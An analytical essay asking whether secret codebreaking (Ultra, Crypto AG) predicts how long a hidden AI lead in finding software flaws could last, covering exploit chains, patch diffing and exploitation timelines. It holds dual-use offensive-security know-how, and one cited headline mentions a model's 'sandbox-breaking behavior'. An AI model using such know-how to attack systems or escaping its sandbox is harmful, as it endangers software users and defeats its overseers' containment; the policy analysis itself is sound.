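# Why secret codebreaking is a poor guide to hidden AI advantages in cyber operations

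## The argument from secret codebreaking to hidden AI cyber leads

Intelligence services have sometimes kept a technical advantage secret from a rival for years. Britain read German military messages through most of the Second World War. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later secretly owned a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. In 2026, AI models began to find hundreds of mistakes in heavily tested software, which made another kind of advantage possible. Someone who knows the older cases may infer that a government or an AI company could keep a lead in this new skill secret for just as long. Whether that inference is sound matters to anyone who has to estimate what a rival already has.

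### Ciphers and software flaws

A cipher scrambles messages so that only holders of the right key can read them. A very simple one moves every letter three places along the alphabet, turning ATTACK into DWWDFN. The key is the number three, and a recipient who has it moves each letter back. Cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, means reading enciphered messages, or recovering their keys, without help from anyone who holds the key. Breaking the three-place cipher takes minutes. E is the most common letter in English, so if H appears most often in a long intercepted message, H probably stands for E and the key is three. Serious ciphers have vastly more possible keys and hide such patterns much better.

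A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives an example from Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. The code that lays out tables on a web page stored a number in a space too small for anything above 65,535, so a page with more table rows than that could make the number overflow. Fuzzers, programs that feed software semi-random input to see what breaks, had missed this flaw for years.

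The table flaw was a zero-day until somebody at Mozilla learned of it. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not know about it. An exploit is working code or input that uses a flaw to gain access or control. Here it would be a web page with an oversized table that let the page's author run commands on a visitor's computer. A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, such as a new version of Firefox that handles the extra rows correctly. It works only on computers where somebody has installed it.

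### Ultra and Crypto AG

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, above all from Enigma, the machine the German army, air force and navy used to encipher their radio messages. Operators changed its settings every day. Polish mathematicians had broken Enigma in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German air force messages regularly from the spring of 1940 and much of the naval traffic from 1941. For about ten months in 1942 they could not read messages to and from the Atlantic U-boats, because the German navy had given those boats a machine with a fourth rotor. Otherwise they kept reading Enigma messages until Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the German command trusted the machine to the end. Most of the public learned of Ultra only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former air force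 intelligence officer who had helped distribute the material, published *The Ultra Secret*.

The Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin founded Crypto AG, which made cipher machines in Switzerland. The CIA and West Germany's Federal Intelligence Service (BND) signed a secret agreement about the company in Munich in 1970 and then ran it jointly, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The BND called the operation Rubicon and the Americans called it Minerva. Customers did not know who owned the company. Daily Sabah (2020) reported that some 120 countries bought from Crypto AG between the end of the Second World War and the start of this century, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American governments, and that the two services rigged the machines so they could easily break the messages. According to Crypto Museum, two of whose researchers advised the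 journalists who uncovered the story, the operation began as a simple effort to deny strong ciphers to certain countries and grew into active interference with the product. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television exposed it in a joint investigation in February 2020.

### What AI models can find

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software when given ordinary debugging tools and no specialized instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the same model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

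Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. The company gave selected software makers access under a program called Project Glasswing, rather than releasing the model to the public, so that they could repair their products first. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that its work with an early version found 271 flaws, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its engineers judged the model as capable as the best human researchers, but had not seen it find anything that an elite human could not have found.

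Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases. Other models found another third, and older methods such as fuzzing found the rest.

Engineers give the model one file of source code, tell it that the file contains a bug, and ask it to find the bug and build a test case that triggers it. The model makes a guess, writes the test, runs it against the browser and revises the guess if nothing breaks. Many copies work on different files at the same time. Mozilla's staff and tools then remove duplicates, judge how serious each finding is, and write and ship the fixes. In earlier trials, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms for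 the method to be practical. Mozilla credits the change to both better models and better ways of steering them, so only part of the jump from 22 to 271 reflects the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mozilla built its own system only after Anthropic had sent in the first reports, and Opus 4.6 found many more unknown flaws when run in that system.

Most of the 271 flaws would not have let an attacker into a computer on their own. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few powers, and an attacker generally has to chain several exploits to get out of it. Mozilla assumes that any dangerous type of memory error might be exploitable, and does not usually build exploits to check. Buyers on the private market pay for the finished chain. Pesoli and colleagues cite the broker Crowdfense, which offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and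 they stress that such sums buy exclusive, working capability, which a raw bug report does not provide.

By November 2026 models were doing much of that further work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model built to find exploitable flaws and confirm they are real. The model identified 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). It also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and produced 948 working exploits that raise an intruder's privileges on a Linux machine. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above its predecessors' "High" rating. One way to reach that level, as OpenAI defines it, is to find zero-days and write working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human help.

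Anthropic's newest model for this work, Claude Mythos 5.2, also dates from November. In one test, it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known flaws, against 81.3% for the company's Opus 5.5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Firefox was a harder test, because Mozilla had already spent most of a year using earlier models to clear it of bugs. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results.

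Totals across all software are harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source projects as of November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain the software, some without an outside check, and knew of patches for 629. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 entries in CVE, the public catalog of flaws, or about 0.5% of the year's total, and finds that attackers have used only two of them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. This is a good reason not to take candidate counts at face value. The count of two exploited flaws is weaker evidence about secret use, since Anthropic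 reported these flaws to get them fixed, and an attacker with the same list would have told nobody.

Other counts still point to a large change. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Comparisons over time need care because Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs under one CVE entry and now publishes a separate advisory for each, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). April's 423 covered a month of releases, so the lower figure for this single release does not show that Firefox is running out of flaws.

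### The argument in steps

The inference from codebreaking to AI can be laid out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A secret technical lead gives its holder access to rivals' secrets.
2. The rivals do not know that the holder has the lead.
3. The holder can profit from the access without the rivals finding out.
4. So the lead lasts.

Ultra and Crypto AG fit all four lines reasonably well. In the AI version, the lead is a model that finds software flaws nobody else can. Its holder turns some of them into exploits, enters rivals' computers and copies their data. The second premise looks especially safe, because a zero-day is by definition a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and the maker's customers are unlikely to know more.

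This wording is a reconstruction from things that people have said separately. Several of them come up in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast conversation between the host, Jordan Schneider, and two former US officials soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Schneider compared sole possession of such a model to the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and to the "happy times" of the U-boats in 1942. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, came close to stating the first three premises in one sentence: if "you're the only one, and defense doesn't know, it's pretty open season." Mythos Preview had found old flaws, one of them 27 years old, in open-source code that everyone had assumed was secure. Sulmeyer had spoken to one of the code's original developers, whose first response was silence.

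Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, thought that a state with such a model would use it mainly for espionage and for gaining hidden, lasting access to other people's networks. A government that truly wanted to go on the offensive, he said, "would want this kept quiet so that people don't go looking for it." This partly supports the argument, because it explains why a government would choose secrecy: defenders start searching once they hear what is possible. But it doesn't show that the government could keep the secret.

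Neither guest drew the argument's conclusion. Buchanan accepted that others would catch up with Mythos, but thought the computing power it needs, and export controls on that power, would delay them for a while. Sulmeyer described cyber operations as a race between attackers who know of a problem and defenders who must find it, fix it and distribute the fix. He guessed that the time before such models spread was "probably not a ton."

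The conclusion follows from the three premises only if a lead can end solely because the target learns of it. Ultra did not meet that condition. The fourth rotor shut Bletchley Park out of the Atlantic U-boat traffic for most of 1942, although Germany had never concluded that Britain was reading Enigma. A lead can also end because a third party makes the same discovery. And "the lead" may mean one flaw, a stock of flaws or the model that keeps finding them, and these may not all last equally long.

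Whether the argument carries over to AI therefore depends on the answers to more particular questions:

1. What corresponds to the broken cipher: a flaw, or the finding system, meaning the AI model with its tools and computing power?
2. How can the target close the weakness, and can it do so by accident?
3. How likely is a rival to find the same weakness independently?
4. Can the target see the weakness being used?
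5. When a target does discover an attack, what else does the discovery give away?
6. Can the finding system itself stay secret?
7. With numbers in place of adjectives, how much is a hidden advantage worth, and for how long?
8. Does the comparison hold up better where AI attacks the ciphers themselves?

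## Decide what corresponds to the broken cipher

Anyone who compares an AI lead with Ultra has to say whether the lead is one flaw, a stock of flaws, or the system that finds them, because each gives a different amount of access and its owner can lose it in different ways. "Breaking Enigma" also needs defining, since it could mean knowing how the machine worked, recovering one day's key, or being able to recover the next day's.

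### How one Enigma key opened a network

Pressing a letter on an Enigma sent current through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, and then through three rotors, wired wheels that turned as the operator typed. A reflector sent the current back by another route to light up the cipher letter. Two operators whose machines had the same settings could read each other's messages. The German forces therefore grouped stations that had to communicate into networks and gave each network a monthly sheet with settings for each day. The sheet specified the rotors and their order, the ring setting for each rotor, and the letters to connect on the plugboard. The operator chose only the rotors' starting position, a new one for each message.

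*Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), puts the theoretical number of ciphering possibilities at 3 × 10¹¹⁴. Nearly all of that number comes from the possible wirings of the rotors and reflector. In practice, every army and air force machine drew on the same few rotors. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out their wiring with the help of documents that a German traitor had sold to France, which left only the settings to find. There were 60 ways to place three of five rotors, 17,576 starting positions and about 150 trillion ways to connect ten pairs of letters on the plugboard. That makes more than 10²⁰ combinations even without counting the ring settings, far too many to try one by one.

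The codebreakers' shortcut was the crib, a piece of German text they guessed a message contained. Naval weather messages were useful because they often included the word for "weather forecast." The bombe, a machine that Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed, ran through the rotor positions and discarded those that could not turn the crib into the matching part of the intercepted message. If the crib had a G where the message had an L, for example, a position had to be able to turn G into L. Welchman's contribution used the fact that if the plugboard turned A into E, it also turned E into A. This cut the surviving positions from thousands to a few.

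Staff tested each surviving result on a second machine and rejected it if it required one letter to be plugged to two others, as *running the bombe* explains. The codebreakers deduced the rest of the day's key from a correct result. They then set a modified British cipher machine to that key and typed in the network's other intercepts.

A good guess about one message could let codebreakers read many. CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Keys* gives an example from July 10, 1941, in which one key decrypts seven army messages, each with its own starting position. The key doesn't decrypt two others from the same batch. CryptoCellar suspects that they came from a different network, and one of them does decrypt with other ring and plugboard settings.

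How much traffic the codebreakers could read with one key depended on the size of its network. Hundreds of networks existed during the war, with about 50 operating at any one time. One air force key, which Bletchley Park called Red, served all units on all fronts, according to Chris Intel Corner (2012), a blog on intelligence history. In 1942, all three German services introduced more keys, dividing their traffic by region and command, which gave the codebreakers more work.

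The work also started again every day, because a recovered key was normally no use for the next day's messages. *The History of Hut 6 Vol. 3* records monthly totals of 160 and 241 breaks by Hut 6, the Bletchley Park section that attacked army and air force Enigma. Britain's lasting advantage was its knowledge of the machine, its bombes, its staff and its supply of cribs.

The shared design also limited what Germany could change. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, could not give them a completely new machine because they had to communicate with the rest of the navy. The fourth rotor he added therefore had a neutral position in which the machine behaved like the old three-rotor one. Shore weather stations could read only three-rotor messages, so U-boats used the neutral position for weather reports. Bletchley Park discovered this in December 1942, with help from codebooks British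 sailors had taken from a sinking U-boat. It could then find the three-rotor setting in the usual way and try the fourth rotor's 26 positions on the day's other messages.

### How Crypto AG's rigged algorithms worked

Crypto AG built the weakness into its machines. The electronic ones used shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold a 1 or a 0. At every step the register outputs the bit at its left end, moves the others one place left, and fills the gap on the right with the sum of certain cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0. In the simplest kind of cipher built this way, each 1 in the output flips the corresponding bit of the message, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The recipient's machine has the same key, so it produces the same stream and flips the bits back.

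Suppose a four-cell register starts at 1000. At each step it outputs its first bit, shifts the others forward, and fills the empty last cell with the sum, modulo 2, of the two bits that were in front before the shift. It produces 100010011010111 and then repeats. The stream looks irregular, but someone who knows that the register has four cells needs only eight consecutive bits to work out the rule and predict the rest. An eavesdropper can get those bits by guessing part of a message, much as Bletchley Park did with cribs. A secure machine combines longer registers in ways that prevent this kind of prediction.

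Peter Jenks of the NSA designed the combination of shift registers used in the H-460, Crypto AG's first shift-register machine. According to Crypto Museum's *H-460*, the output appeared random but was predictable enough for the NSA to break.

The NSA still had to do the codebreaking. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* explains that the backdoor was generally a weakened algorithm, which somebody who knew about the weakness could break with enough computing power. One voice encryptor was an exception, because it hid the key in the signal at the start of each transmission. People who were not meant to know about a weakness could also find it. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, found that 100 characters of known text were enough to break its HC-500 machines. The company had already sold more than 1,700 of them, and the NSA had to design a fix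 that would still let it read the messages.

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG. By about 1980 it could read 96% of the intercepted traffic from electronic machines that American or German intelligence had influenced. The CIA steered weaker machines to governments across the Middle East, Latin America and Africa, according to the University of Warwick's *operation rubicon*. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) names Italy and Greece as allies that were also targeted, and says that only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland were immune.

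The customers shared a supplier that would replace one algorithm the NSA could break with another. No single secret formula opened all their messages. Italy and Egypt discovered the H-460's weakness in 1976, and the following year each country that used the machine received its own variant. Neighbors could not use their own machines to read one another's messages, but the NSA could read them all, with more effort than before.

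That arrangement sometimes failed for a single customer. When Syria found that its voice encryptor was weak, Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG's head of research, gave it a secure replacement. The NSA then lost the Syrian traffic but no other customer's. Proof of who owned the company, however, would have endangered the whole operation.

### One software flaw, followed through the same steps

An intelligence service that found the Firefox table flaw before Mozilla did would have had a possible way into one product, and only into versions with the faulty code. The target would have to use Firefox and open the service's web page. A working exploit would then give the service control of a process inside the browser's sandbox. The service would need another flaw to escape the sandbox, and perhaps one more in Windows, macOS or Linux to gain full control of the machine. Code written for one of those operating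 systems would rarely work unchanged on another.

Claude Mythos Preview has built such a chain. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, reports that the model combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox and raise its privileges on the operating system. Anthropic said this would have taken security experts weeks. AI clearly makes chains easier to build, but fixing any one flaw in a chain still stops it on updated machines until the attacker finds a substitute.

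Prices show how specific exploits are to their targets. Pesoli and colleagues list separate 2024 offers from Crowdfense of up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for the Safari browser and $3 million for Chrome. WhatsApp or iMessage exploits could bring $3 million to $5 million. The highest prices go to exploit chains that work remotely on the versions a buyer needs, without the victim clicking anything and with little risk of detection. A buyer who wanted to reach users of all these products would need a collection of exploits.

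Breaking into a network is also only part of an operation. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Newer models are stronger, so the success rate is a poor guide to what attackers can do now, but the number of steps still shows how much work an attack involves. Real networks differ, and an attacker has to explore each one, even if an AI does most of the exploring. By contrast, once Bletchley Park had a day's key, reading another message from the same radio network only required setting its starting position and typing it in.

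A single flaw is therefore a poor match for a broken cipher. It can be just as secret, but it usually gives access to much less, and each new target requires a separate operation.

### Why a stock is harder to lose

A broken cipher gave codebreakers great reach, but they could lose all of it at once. When Dönitz added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines of the Atlantic U-boats, the Allies could no longer read their traffic. The Soviet Union changed all its cipher systems in 1948 and supplied new ones to North Korea, and Crypto Museum says that the United States was then unable to read North Korean messages during the Korean War.

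A varied stock of flaws is less fragile. Suppose an intelligence service holds 40 flaws in phones, browsers, routers and mail servers from a dozen makers. A browser update might break three of its exploit chains, but the other flaws would still be usable. Governments already keep such stocks. IAPS describes a Chinese system that passes newly discovered flaws to the state, which either reports them to developers or keeps them for offensive operations.

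The number of flaws in a stock can be a misleading measure of its strength. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws, so a service with 40 flaws, all in Firefox, might have lost many of them that day. A flaw in one router is useless against a target that uses a different one. An estimate of a rival's stock should start with the products it covers and the exploit chains it can complete.

A large, varied stock of flaws is also harder to keep entirely secret, because a product's maker might find any of them and a victim might notice an intruder during any operation. A lead that depends on one broken cipher can hardly outlast its secrecy, since a target that learns its cipher is broken will replace it. But the owner of a stock of flaws can have several exposed every year, so that rivals know roughly what it is doing, and still have plenty of ways in.

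### Finding flaws on demand

Even a good stock may contain nothing that fits a particular target. IAPS contrasts such a "static inventory" with a more ambitious approach, in which a state with enough computing power trains and runs specialized AI systems to find flaws on demand in the software a target uses.

Suppose the target is a ministry whose staff connect from home through one brand of network gateway. The attacker learns the model and version, obtains a copy, and has the finding system search it for flaws. The system turns a promising flaw into an exploit and tests it on the copy before anyone approaches the ministry. If the maker fixes the flaw a month later, the attacker runs the search again. IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose strategic value if many actors start finding the same ones. That would do more harm to a state that relies on its inventory than to one that can keep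 finding new flaws.

The comparison with Ultra works best when the hidden advantage is a system for finding software flaws. Bletchley Park lost its keys every day but kept reading messages because it could recover new ones. The system corresponds to the bombes and the people who ran them, and a single flaw corresponds to one day's key. Capacity matters in both cases. British industry built about 210 bombes during the war, and making the four-rotor kind took resources from the three-rotor machines needed for army and air force keys. A state with limited computing power would likewise have to choose which software to search.

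But a bombe's task was easier in one respect. It searched a limited set of settings, and if the crib was right and the machine was of the expected type, the answer was in that set. A program may contain no flaw that would get this attacker into this target, or none that the model can detect. The attacker may also be unable to get a copy, since some organizations run software written only for them. Recovering one day's key also did not make the next day's harder to find, whereas fixing a flaw leaves one fewer in the program. New code brings new flaws, but Mozilla has reported that each round of AI searching left fewer and subtler ones to find.

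A system that finds vulnerabilities could therefore be a more durable advantage than any single stockpiled flaw, even if it couldn't break into every target. We can't infer from the secrecy of individual zero-days whether its owner could hide it.

### When many targets share a component

A reasonable objection to focusing on particular products is that much of the world's software contains the same parts. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, runs most web servers and every Android phone. Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Opera share a browser engine. OpenSSL handles encrypted connections for many servers. A flaw in one of these might look almost as universal as a broken cipher.

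The best example is the flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, an open-source component that Java programs use to keep logs. IAPS notes that the discovery put millions of systems at risk overnight. An attacker only had to get a vulnerable server to log a line of specially written text, and the server could then fetch and run the attacker's code. Flaws like this weaken the contrast with ciphers, because anyone who had found this one earlier and kept quiet would have had access to a very wide range of targets.

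Most flaws in shared components are less convenient for an attacker, partly because of where the component sits. A kernel flaw often helps only someone who already has a foothold on the machine. That was true of GPT-6 Cyber's 948 Linux exploits, which could complete attacks on many kinds of systems, but the intruder would need another way to get in. A flaw in a browser engine usually leaves the attacker inside a sandbox.

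Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, came closer to codebreaking. It let an outsider read pieces of a server's memory, which sometimes contained the server's private key. With that key, an eavesdropper could decipher some of the traffic they had already recorded from the server. But only certain releases of version 1.0.1 had the flaw, and servers on the older 1.0.0 or 0.9.8 did not. Each server also had its own key, so an attacker had to query servers one by one, whereas a single Red key was enough to read a day's general traffic for the whole German air force.

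Shared components also bring back the danger of losing everything at once. If half of a service's chains begin with the same library, one fix to that library threatens all of those chains wherever administrators install it. If a rival's stock depends heavily on a few common components, that is a reason to expect both wider access and a more sudden loss.

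## Ask how the target can close the weakness

A secret way into a rival's computers or messages is useful until someone closes it, and that person may not know anyone was using it. Software makers fix hundreds of flaws every month. Governments replace their ciphers far less often, and the work usually takes years.

### Repairing a flaw

Someone reports a flaw such as the Firefox table overflow to Mozilla, ideally with a web page that crashes the browser. An engineer fixes the code, Mozilla releases a new version, and each copy of Firefox installs it.

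A Mozilla engineer who opens the test page and sees the browser crash has enough proof to fix the flaw, even if nobody there believes a spy is at work. The new version opens the same websites as the old one, so users can update without coordinating.

Installing a patch is often the slowest step, and how long it takes depends on what else it might break. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that some of his colleagues seem to spend all their working hours planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running data centers, while their own workstations update curl automatically. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, as cited by the security company Tenable.

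### Replacing a cipher

A government whose cipher has failed must first accept that outsiders can read its messages. It must then design a better system, send new machines or software and keys to every correspondent, and retire the old system. The first step is hard because eavesdropping leaves no direct evidence comparable to a crashed browser. The government sees only indirect signs, such as enemy convoys that keep avoiding its submarines.

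Admiral Dönitz became suspicious when his U-boats' results fell. According to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, German intelligence assured him that nobody could break Enigma, but he insisted on strengthening it anyway. On February 1, 1942, the Atlantic U-boats switched to the four-rotor machine.

The extra rotor was only part of what shut Bletchley Park out. The codebreakers had found its wiring in December 1941, according to CryptoCellar. But the German navy also gave the U-boats a separate key and issued a new edition of the codebook for weather reports, which deprived the codebreakers of their cribs. Britain also had no four-rotor bombes and too few three-rotor ones to handle the extra combinations, according to Tony Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*. Even with the codebooks captured on October 30, 1942, Bletchley Park could not report U-boat positions again until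 December 13, according to *Triton Strikes Back*. While Bletchley Park was shut out, U-boats sank more than two million tons of Allied supplies, according to the International Spy Museum's *Four Rotor Enigma Machine*.

Poland had suffered a similar loss earlier. Wilcox explains that its codebreaking machine of 1938 linked six copies of Enigma. That year Germany gave its operators five rotors to choose from instead of three, and the Poles would have needed sixty linked copies to keep up. So a target can disrupt codebreaking by accident too, but Germany had to issue new parts and instructions to whole networks to do so.

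Modern ciphers mostly run as software, so replacing one usually doesn't require shipping new cipher machines, but both ends of a conversation still need the new method. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) describes what has to change for the move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer ciphers and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Engineers have to revise the rules computers use to agree on a cipher, the software libraries that applications call, and the systems that issue digital certificates. They also have to upgrade or redesign the hardware that stores keys, since the new keys are often larger.

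The often-repeated estimate that moving from a new standard to full use can take 10 to 20 years comes from a draft paper by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) uses it to argue that a broken cipher would stay in common use for much of that time. The argument is sound for the internet as a whole, but the estimate starts when a standard is ready, so it leaves out the design work. NIST asked for post-quantum candidates in 2016 and published its first three standards in 2024. One candidate, SIKE, passed NIST's early rounds before researchers broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary PC.

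The estimate also runs until full integration, and it describes orderly past migrations. A foreign ministry that wants to protect its phones and embassies could finish much sooner than the last bank or power station. Moody and colleagues note that some internet protocols need little more than an identifier for the new algorithm. Still, most computer systems were not built for a quick change of cipher, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Cybersecurity Center Outlines Roadmap for Secure Migration*, and retiring SHA-1, an older algorithm for checking that data has not changed, took years. The US government's target for completing the post-quantum change is 2035, according to Encryption Consulting.

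### Repairs by people who suspect nothing

A programmer who rewrites Firefox's table code to make it faster could remove the overflow without noticing it. A company could replace a component that contains a flaw just to save money. An intelligence service that relied on either piece of code would lose its access, even though nobody had detected an attack. Anyone who keeps a secret stock of flaws has always faced this risk. AI scanning makes it much larger, because a software maker can now search a whole program for flaws instead of waiting for someone to come across one.

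In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank expects companies and governments to scan their software with models like Mythos Preview and fix the flaws they find, including ones that intelligence services have kept for years. The services' sources will then "go dark," and each service will rush to find replacements, probably using its own AI.

Suppose a browser contains 1,000 dangerous flaws, an intelligence service knows ten of them, and the maker's scan removes 271. If the service's flaws are as easy to find as the others, it should expect to lose about three. It would lose a larger share of the exploits that chain several flaws together. A chain that needs three of the flaws survives only if the scan misses all three, and the chance of that is about 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or 39%. Repeated scans would reduce that chance further. The actual losses depend on how much the two searches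 overlap, and would be smaller if the service's flaws are unusually hard to find, or larger if it found them with much the same model as the maker used.

Blank also writes that a number of the flaws Mythos Preview found were really exploits that states had built over decades, but he gives no evidence for this. A flaw's age doesn't show that a state knew about it, because a flaw can sit in old code for decades without anyone noticing. Public data on attacks doesn't support the claim either. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Patrick Garrity counted 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws. His count can't rule out Blank's claim, though, since a careful state would have kept its attacks out of the record.

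Blank's more modest prediction is well founded for software that its makers scan and its users update promptly. An intelligence service with a stock of browser exploits should expect to lose many of them. Blank also expects county water utilities, regional hospitals and small suppliers to stay unpatched for years, so a flaw patched on a defense ministry's laptops may still be exploitable at its suppliers.

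### How attackers learn from a patch

An attacker who has both the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what changed. For the table flaw, the new code would give the row number more space, which would show the attacker that a page with an oversized table triggers the flaw. For open-source programs, anyone can read the change line by line. For other programs, specialists compare the compiled files, which takes more skill.

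Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and concludes that it now matters more for everyone to patch at the same time, at least against opportunistic attackers without much skill. If one version of Linux ships the fix on Monday and another ships it two weeks later, users of the second are exposed for those two weeks to anyone who has read the first fix.

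Attacks in 2025 on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, show how attackers can lose exclusive use of an exploit. At least two groups used the flaw before a patch existed, and three more began after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The first groups could still attack organizations that had not updated, but other groups were now using the flaw too.

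When a patch is released, a state with a hidden lead therefore loses access to the well-run targets and loses its exclusive access to the rest. Quietly replacing a cipher does not reveal the old one's weakness to others. When Dönitz added his rotor, no third country learned how to read the three-rotor messages that the rest of the German navy was still sending. Publicly announcing that a cipher is weak would be more like releasing a patch, because every capable eavesdropper would then target the people who had not yet switched.

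### How fast exploitation follows disclosure

IAPS reports that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The 20-hour figure comes from Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these delays. We can't conclude from it that patching is almost useless, even if defenders take 43 days to patch.

According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the site measures the time from the publication of a flaw's CVE entry in a US database to the earliest exploitation recorded by one of the site's sources. It includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation, about 1.5% of those published, and drops the longest 5% and shortest 5% of delays before averaging. On May 11, 2026, the average for 2026 was 2.4 days, or about 58 hours, based on only 44 flaws. By August 21 it was minus 23 hours, according to Scott Gerlach's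 *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (2026). The average moved from 20 hours to 58 and then below zero within about four months, so it is too unstable to plan around.

The average delay is also biased downward, because a flaw published in 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 cannot be in the data yet. These missing cases can even make the average negative, although Gerlach, who accepts the bias, argues that they can only pull it toward zero. For example, if one flaw is exploited 30 days before disclosure, one on the day itself and one 300 days later, the average delay is 90 days. Someone who calculates the average 100 days after disclosure doesn't know about the third attack and gets minus 15 days.

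The early years have the opposite problem, because few people kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, as Jericho points out in *Zero Day Clock* (2026). If attackers used a flaw that year but the catalogs listed it three years later, the recorded delay could be three years. Jericho, who works on a competing database called VulnDB, adds that a flaw may be public well before it has a CVE entry, so an ordinary attack on a known flaw can look like a zero-day. Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, against VulnDB's 89. The delay has probably fallen since 2018, but part of the recorded drop comes from how people kept the records.

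Garrity measured the delay differently, using all 495 flaws, of any age, for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median delay after CVE publication was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 23% of the flaws were under attack on or before publication day, compared with 29% the year before. Around 200 flaws reached the list within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown sharply. This evidence suggests that attackers are getting faster, but that defenders who patch within a few weeks still prevent many attacks.

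Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a third series, the average time from a patch's release to exploitation. It was 63 days in 2018, minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security. A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch came out. The average includes zero-days, so it doesn't measure how long attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit.

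All three series also depend on someone noticing an attack. Tom's Hardware reports that Zero Day Clock, by its own account, tracks only publicly visible exploits. A flaw that a state had secretly used for five years would be missing from all three series until someone detected an attack.

### What a repair leaves behind

A new cipher protects only the messages sent with it, so an eavesdropper who recorded older messages can keep working on them. The Soviet Union changed its ciphers in 1948, but until 1980 American codebreakers went on deciphering telegrams it had sent in the 1940s, and they identified Soviet spies from them. The project is now known as Venona. Security officials now worry about "harvest now, decrypt later," in which an adversary stores enciphered data until a quantum computer or new mathematics lets them read it. Moody and colleagues give this as a main reason to change ciphers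 before anyone builds such a computer.

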